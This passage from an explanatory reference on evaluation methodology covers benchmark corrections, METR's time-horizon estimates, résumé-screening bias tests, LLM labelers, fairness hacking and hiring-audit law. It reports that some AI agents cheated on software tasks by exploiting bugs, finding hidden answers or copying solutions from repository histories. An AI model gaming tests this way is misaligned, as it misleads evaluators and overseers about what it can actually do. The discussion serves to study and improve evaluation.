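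Scores rose sharply, though the models' ranking stayed similar. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that GPT-5.5 went from roughly 35% to about 72.5% on Tier 4, the hardest set. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in that tier and removed 7. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 and then solved all 12 corrected ones, its score would have risen to about 70%. These changes can explain nearly all of the increase only in that extreme case, and chance or different settings in a new run may also have contributed.

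An evaluator who corrects a question must also decide which models get another try. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organization found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. Only the grading was wrong for one, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers. It had to correct the other problem itself and run models on it again, but it reran only those that had scored above 10% on the tier. This saved work, and the lower-scoring models were unlikely to solve the problem, but they had no chance to gain the point.

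Evaluators usually look for faults among the questions that models fail. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks and uses software tests to check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%), and the most common was that the tests required details the task description didn't mention.

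Removing those 82 tasks would raise a score of 80.9%, the record at the time, to about 97% if the model had solved none of them, but to only about 89% if it had solved 31. The second case is plausible because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training. An audit of failures also misses tasks whose tests are too lenient, so it is much more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

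Reviewers can also disagree about which tasks are faulty. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents, with a human making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, while engineers reviewing separately found 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely to judge tests too lenient.

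The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. The first review found only 531 sound tasks and the second found 482, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count or 105 by the second. Lenient tests can't account for all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks in the first review and about 69 in the second. Some models may have found the answers elsewhere. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

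Removing valid questions also changes scores. For version 1.1 of its knowledge test, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Most models now score lower, although the models haven't changed.

### Agent runs that cheated or crashed

METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI agents by their time horizon. It gives agents software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve to the results:

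P(success) = 1 / [1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))]

Here t is the time the task would take a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

Some agents get a passing score by exploiting a bug or finding the hidden answer. METR used an AI monitor to check 385 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the monitor flagged 27. Human reviewers judged 14 of these to be real cheating. METR also identified seven faulty tasks, for example because they required tools the agent didn't have. It reported the model's time horizon under all four combinations of choices about how to handle the cheating runs and the faulty tasks.

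| | All tasks | Without the seven faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs fail | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating runs count as successes | about 3 h 50 min | about 5 h 15 min |

The treatment of just fourteen runs and seven tasks can nearly double the result. METR chose the lowest figure as its main estimate, which meant counting the cheating runs as failures and keeping the faulty tasks. The first choice is easy to defend, because the agent hadn't done the task. The reason for the second is less obvious. METR had looked for faults only in failed runs, which it called "a highly biased procedure". Removing the faulty tasks also raised the earlier GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so it hardly affected the comparison between the two models.

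How METR (2026) treated cheating affected its results for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, far more than any other choice. METR found more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
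| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The choice of figure also affects which model appears to lead. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares the three figures with an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is above Sol's lowest figure and far below its highest.

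Runs can also fail because the testing system breaks. METR restarts such runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and fails 30, and the other 20 runs crash. Its success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts crashes as failures and 62.5% if the evaluator drops them. Restarting is fairer than either option when the testing system was at fault, but it gives the agent a second chance if the agent caused the crash, for example by filling the disk.

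Even a correction in a model's favor can lower its time horizon. When METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, so it extended further into the long tasks. Using only METR's private tasks lowered the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few public tasks on which the model did well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those public tasks.

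Broken tasks matter most when an evaluator demands near-perfect reliability. METR (2026) points out that if broken tasks kept every model from scoring above 98%, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would be zero for all of them.

### Names in tests of résumé screening

To find out whether a language model treats applicants differently by race, a tester can submit the same résumé under different names. The tester knows which name each résumé carried, but the result depends on which names the tester chooses.

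Some names barely signal race. Smith, for example, is common among both White and Black people, so a test that varied only such surnames could miss a real disparity. Distinctive first names signal race more strongly, but they can also suggest social class, so a gap between two sets of names may not be due to race alone. A model may also respond to how rare a name is.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 résumés under each of eight names. The model recommends 48%, 50%, 50% and 52% of them under the four names associated with White people, and 35%, 45%, 47% and 49% under the four associated with Black people. The average rates are 50% and 44%, so the impact ratio is 0.88. The ratio would have been 0.80 if the tester had used only the first two Black-associated names, and 0.96 with only the last two.

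The significance test also depends on whether the tester treats each résumé or each name as one observation. Treating all 8,000 answers as independent gives a z of 5.4, which is very strong evidence of a gap between these particular names. Treating each name's rate as one observation gives a test statistic of 1.9, below the 2.45 needed for significance with eight names. The second calculation better indicates how the model would treat applicants with other names, and testing more résumés with the same eight names would hardly improve it.

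### Language models as labelers

Evaluators need to label free-text answers before they can count them, for instance as refusals or as unenthusiastic job references. People used to do this labeling, but language models now do much of it. Artificial Analysis grades its knowledge test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it chose because the model's grades matched human grades better than those of three other models did.

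A labeling model can create a false disparity if its error rates differ between groups. Suppose 10% of the references that a tool writes are unenthusiastic, for men and women alike. The labeling model correctly flags 90% of these, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the enthusiastic references for men and 5% of those for women. The measured rates are then 10.8% for men and 13.5% for women. With 2,000 references for each sex, this difference is statistically significant (z = 2.6), even though the true rates are equal.

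In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann and colleagues tested how easily someone could get a false finding by choosing the labeling model and the prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the true labels showed no difference between groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. At least one combination also almost always gave the correct conclusion.

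The 94.4% measures how often someone determined to get a false finding could get one, not how often an honest person would be wrong. Even with perfect labels, 56 independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate would produce at least one false finding about 94% of the time. In the study, larger models carried less risk of a wrong conclusion, but someone using one can still try many prompts.

### Which choices evaluators disclose

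The main independent evaluators now disclose many of the choices that affect their headline figures. METR reports time horizons under different ways of handling cheating, publishes its analysis code and data, and logs its corrections. A correction in March 2026 fixed a modeling mistake and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Epoch AI keeps a dated record of how many problems it has corrected or removed. Artificial Analysis publishes its formulas and shows each model's net score before and after the change to its questions.

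Disclosure is limited even in METR's reports on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had the right to review them before publication because METR had seen confidential information, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Smaller cleaning and scoring decisions are harder to trace. *KGHaluBench* sorts every response into acceptable, hallucinated or declined, and Artificial Analysis adds only a category for partly correct answers, so neither scheme shows how many responses were unreadable. METR says it often has to restart runs, but its description of the process doesn't include how many it restarted for each model.

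Developers' announcements can be less open. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its blog post first listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, so Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. Fortune (2026) traced the change through archived copies of the page. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes to make the numbers its "best estimate of available model performance".

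## Recording the choices and checking someone else's audit

Fortune could compare OpenAI's old and new hallucination rates because archived copies of the original page survived. Most audits leave no such copies, so a reader sees one table and can't tell which others the auditor produced first unless the auditor kept and published a record.

### The auditor's log

The record starts with a plan that the auditor writes before seeing any results. In a hiring audit the data already exist, so the auditor could look at them first. A time-stamped plan is still useful, according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, and it can cover the cleaning steps as well as the tests. The plan is more credible if the employer withholds only the column with the tool's recommendations until the auditor has filed the plan with a third party. The auditor can still use the other columns to count applications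 by job, month and race and to look for duplicates.

From there, the procedure is short:

1. The auditor writes down an answer and a reason for each choice, from the period to the significance test, and names the main result in advance.
2. If the records hold a surprise, the auditor logs the change, the date, the reason and whether any results were visible by then.
3. The auditor keeps the number of applications and recommendations for every group, job and period, as they stood before any merging.
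4. The published report gives the main result beside its alternatives.
5. The report also states what would reverse the verdict.

*From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a survey about AI in facial surgery, has a good format for the second step. Its researchers promise a table of every departure from their plan, with the original decision, the change, the reason and the result of the originally planned analysis. The log below adapts that format to the invented tool, using cases from earlier sections. At the end, the auditor fills in the last two columns, which give the ratio for Black applicants.

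| Decision | Plan | Change and reason | Results seen by then? | Ratio under the plan | Ratio after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | No rule | Remove ten dummy applications made by the vendor's engineers | No | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Unfinished applications | Leave out | None | | 0.84 | |
| Jobs | Pool both | Report each job, because most Black applicants chose job A and most White applicants job B | No | 0.84 | 0.88 (A), 0.43 (B) |
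| Period | Both years | Use only the second year, because the vendor replaced the model after the first | Yes | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Each row changes one decision, and every row after the first leaves out the dummy applications.

The auditor removed the test accounts and separated the jobs before seeing any recommendations, so the main result can include both changes. The change of period came later and favors the vendor. The auditor should therefore keep both years in the main result and publish 0.96 as an alternative, with the vendor's dated release notes as evidence. The auditor should correct outright errors, such as ProPublica's faulty cutoff, whenever they are found, and record the figures before and after in the log.

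The main result is now a ratio of 0.88 for job A and 0.43 for job B. Among applicants of known race, job A would fail the four-fifths rule with 11 fewer recommendations for Black applicants, and job B would pass with 18 more. The auditor would also report a tipping point for the applicants of unknown race, and the pooled ratio, which is 0.76 when people who gave up are counted as rejected.

### Fairness hacking and d-hacking

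A log matters most when the auditor or the client wants a particular answer. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to get one. An analyst can add or remove attributes under a single fairness measure until the result is the one they want, or try different measures on the same attribute.

They tried both on a US survey of medical spending, with a model that predicts how much care people use. For race, 4 of 12 fairness measures indicated bias against White people and the other 8 indicated bias against Black people. Someone who reported only one measure could therefore support either claim, depending on which one they chose.

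The same data contained 134 yes-or-no attributes. The racial gap in true positive rates was 12.1 percentage points, which was statistically significant when tested alone but not after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The correction guards against someone who picks the worst gap from a long list. But it can also help a vendor hide a gap, because testing enough irrelevant attributes will make almost any gap nonsignificant.

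For the invented tool, the number of tests determines whether the gap between Black and White applicants is significant. The gap has a 1.8% probability of arising by chance, so it is significant if the auditor tests only this gap. If the auditor compares all four other groups with White applicants and corrects for four tests, the threshold falls to 1.25% and the gap is no longer significant. Either approach is defensible, so the plan has to specify the number of tests.

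*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) is about the developer's choice of model. In discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, a developer trains many models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups on a particular test sample, even though that gap may be small by luck. Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to equalize men's and women's rates of positive predictions, and repeated this with ten random splits into training and test data.

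| Model | Average gap over ten divisions (points) | Gap on one selected division (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

On the selected division, the model with the largest average gap looked the fairest. In a separate test, logistic regression had a gap of 8.7 points in the part of Boston where the researchers had trained it and 30.6 points in another part. An honest audit of real decisions would eventually expose a model chosen this way, but fairness hacking is harder to expose because it happens inside the audit.

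In both, the result influences the choice, which isn't true of ordinary discretion, but outsiders can't observe that influence. Intent doesn't reliably distinguish them from ordinary discretion either, because Black and colleagues include developers who overfit by accident. Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute over COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but add that they can't say either side did it intentionally. Northpointe and ProPublica each had a respectable reason for their preferred measure, and each measure supported the side that chose it.

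### What New York's auditors described

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners about their work under Local Law 144 in its first months. One auditor said the guidance barely covered how to sample the data, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors said they would never do this. Anyone who did would be unlikely to admit it in an interview, so the study is better evidence that auditors could pick favorable rows than of how often they do.

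Clients also influenced the data. Some supplied only a little at first and gave full access after the initial results indicated a problem. If other clients stop after a good first result, only bad results get rechecked. Another auditor described clients who, after bad results, suggested that they must have sent the wrong data. That is sometimes true, so the log should record each delivery of data and what the client knew when sending it.

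Some auditors inferred race, ethnicity or sex from names, although the city doesn't allow it. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. If the auditor splits both the recommended and the rejected applicants evenly, men and women will have identical selection rates no matter which applicants the tool recommended.

Nine interviewees called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to address for their clients, even though Local Law 144 doesn't mention it. An auditor whose client wants every ratio above 0.8 has a reason to prefer the defensible choices that raise the ratios. One interviewee also objected that the city compares each group with the one the tool selected most often, which nobody knows until the results are in. Analysts of disparate impact traditionally name the protected group before they look at the data.

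### Whether advance plans reduce selective reporting

The best evidence comes from economics. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading journals. Registering a study in advance made no detectable difference by itself, because many registrations were too vague to constrain the analysis. Studies that also had a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking and publication bias, though researchers who write detailed plans may be more careful anyway, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. An auditor's plan should still be detailed, because a plan to "clean the data and calculate impact ratios" would rule out almost none of the choices described in this reference.

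Plans also do little unless someone compares them with the finished work. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, found that more than two-thirds of preregistered articles reported hypotheses that weren't in the plan. It cites an examination of 459 psychology studies, which found that 52% left out a planned hypothesis and 57% added a new one. It also cites a study of 201 preregistered articles with public peer reviews, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the plan.

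Departures from the plan can be legitimate. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers either followed their plan or disclosed every change, but it also lists good reasons to deviate, including unforeseen events, mistakes in the plan and assumptions that turn out to be false. Recruitment exports contain many such surprises. An auditor who kept the ten dummy applications because the plan had no rule for them would report the wrong ratio.

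### Questions for a reader

A reader who receives someone else's audit can start with the checks that need only the published table.

| Question | Warning sign | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tables agree? | Different totals for the same group | Published table |
| Could each rate come from a whole number of people? | A rate of 32% in a group of 20 | Published table |
| Does any group have a rate but no ratio? | The missing ratio would be the lowest | Published table |
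| Which group is the standard? | A ratio above one | Published table |
| How many people are of unknown race or sex? | Enough to reverse the verdict | Published table |
| Could chance explain the gap, or hide one? | A verdict based only on the 0.8 line | Published table |
| Why this period and these jobs? | The period starts or ends at no natural break | Auditor's explanation |
| Did the plan come before the results? | No date, or a date after the auditor received the outcomes | Plan and log |
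| What else did the auditor try? | One result and no alternatives | Log |
| Who chose the records? | The client sent more after a first result | Log |
| Does the result hold within each job? | One figure for very different jobs | Counts by job |
| Who is missing? | No count of unfinished applications or failed matches | Raw records |

The second check works because only a few rates are possible in a small group. With 20 applicants, every possible rate is a multiple of 5%, so a reported rate of 32% must be a mistake or come from a different set of people than the count. For groups of 100 or more, the check needs rates reported with decimals.

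Suppose the invented employer publishes the summary that New York requires and omits the ratio for the group of 20. A reader could still calculate that ratio and test the gap between Black and White applicants. But the summary would not show the ratio of 0.43 for job B, or that the model had changed between the two years. A table may therefore pass all six of the first checks and still omit the most important result.

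Warning signs are reasons to ask the auditor a question. For instance, a ratio above one may come from an unusual comparison group that the auditor has explained.

### What the rules require

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the table and an explanation of the data, but not a plan, a log or alternative results. Until recently, the city hardly checked even the table. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP staff hadn't used the department's own enforcement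 workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The law depends on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. DCWP has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Stronger enforcement would catch missing audits and faulty tables, but an auditor who tried six periods and published the best result would still have complied with the law.

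Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required notices about AI since January 1, 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the European Union's AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. Its new Article 4a gives organizations a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. DLA Piper explains that developers of high-risk systems may use such data only where strictly necessary, and must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. An auditor who relies on the article will therefore need a written reason for using people's ethnicity. That reason is a useful start to a log, but the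 public won't learn from it which analyses the auditor ran. Many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, now start in 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Professional standards also left these choices open when Groves and colleagues did their interviews. Auditors had no formally recognized standard for auditing algorithms. One firm borrowed ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work, which covers the duties of an independent assessor but not what to do with repeat applicants. Interviewees disagreed about who was an auditor. Some rejected the title for themselves, and some employers treated another department of the same company as independent. Groves and colleagues recommend defined standards of practice and an oversight body like the one for US financial auditors.

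### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have become much less likely to act on what an audit finds. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, according to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Courthouse News, 2026). The office would accept any rational business reason for a hiring practice and require plaintiffs to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and to identify an equally effective, less harmful alternative. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

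The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the Civil Rights Act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers from AI tools that create unfair barriers. If courts adopt the Justice Department's view of causation, a pooled ratio will help a plaintiff less, and counts for each job and hiring stage will help more.

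Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its tool is fair should have to show that its figures aren't a product of chance or of a convenient comparison group. Courts have long required plaintiffs to show the same about a disparity.

### The costs of publishing more

Detailed counts can expose individuals, even when each table looks harmless. Suppose an auditor publishes that the tool recommended 6 of 20 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants, and also publishes an alternative count of 6 out of 19 that leaves out one late application. The difference shows that the tool did not recommend the late applicant. The auditor can avoid this by giving the full counts to a regulator and publishing only alternatives that differ by many people.

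Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold counts than to withhold a model. Readers can learn something about the employer's hiring from the number of Black applicants recommended for job B, but very little about how the tool works. But confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors kept some of the auditors in New York from getting the data at all.

Legal exposure is the most serious drawback for an employer. The invented employer would give potential plaintiffs a ratio of 0.43 that the law never required it to calculate. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body has offered a safe harbor to employers who publish audits under a local law. It puts the maximum cost of ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost far more. That may help explain why its investigators found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers, though many of the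 others may not have used a tool that the law covers. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their audits, which would help keep unfavorable findings out of court. A safe harbor for published alternatives would encourage openness, but it could take evidence away from the applicants with the strongest claims.

A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring everyone to use one method. Results would be comparable, nobody could choose a measure because it gave a favorable result, and a small employer would need less expert advice. But every audit would then miss the same problems. A tool can pass under New York's formula while failing badly for one job, and an auditor who follows the formula exactly has done nothing wrong. Auditors would also still have to decide how to clean the data, and Huntington-Klein and Portner's experiment suggests that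 they would still disagree.

Black and colleagues suggest that regulators run some tests themselves, using hypothetical applicants the developer hasn't seen, much as bank regulators run stress tests. Developers can gradually tune their models even to a hidden test, so the regulator would have to keep changing it. For audits of real records, a regulator could set the cleaning rules and the headline formula and still require a log and a breakdown by job. The invented employer's 0.84 could then be compared with other employers' ratios, and the 0.43 would appear in the same table.
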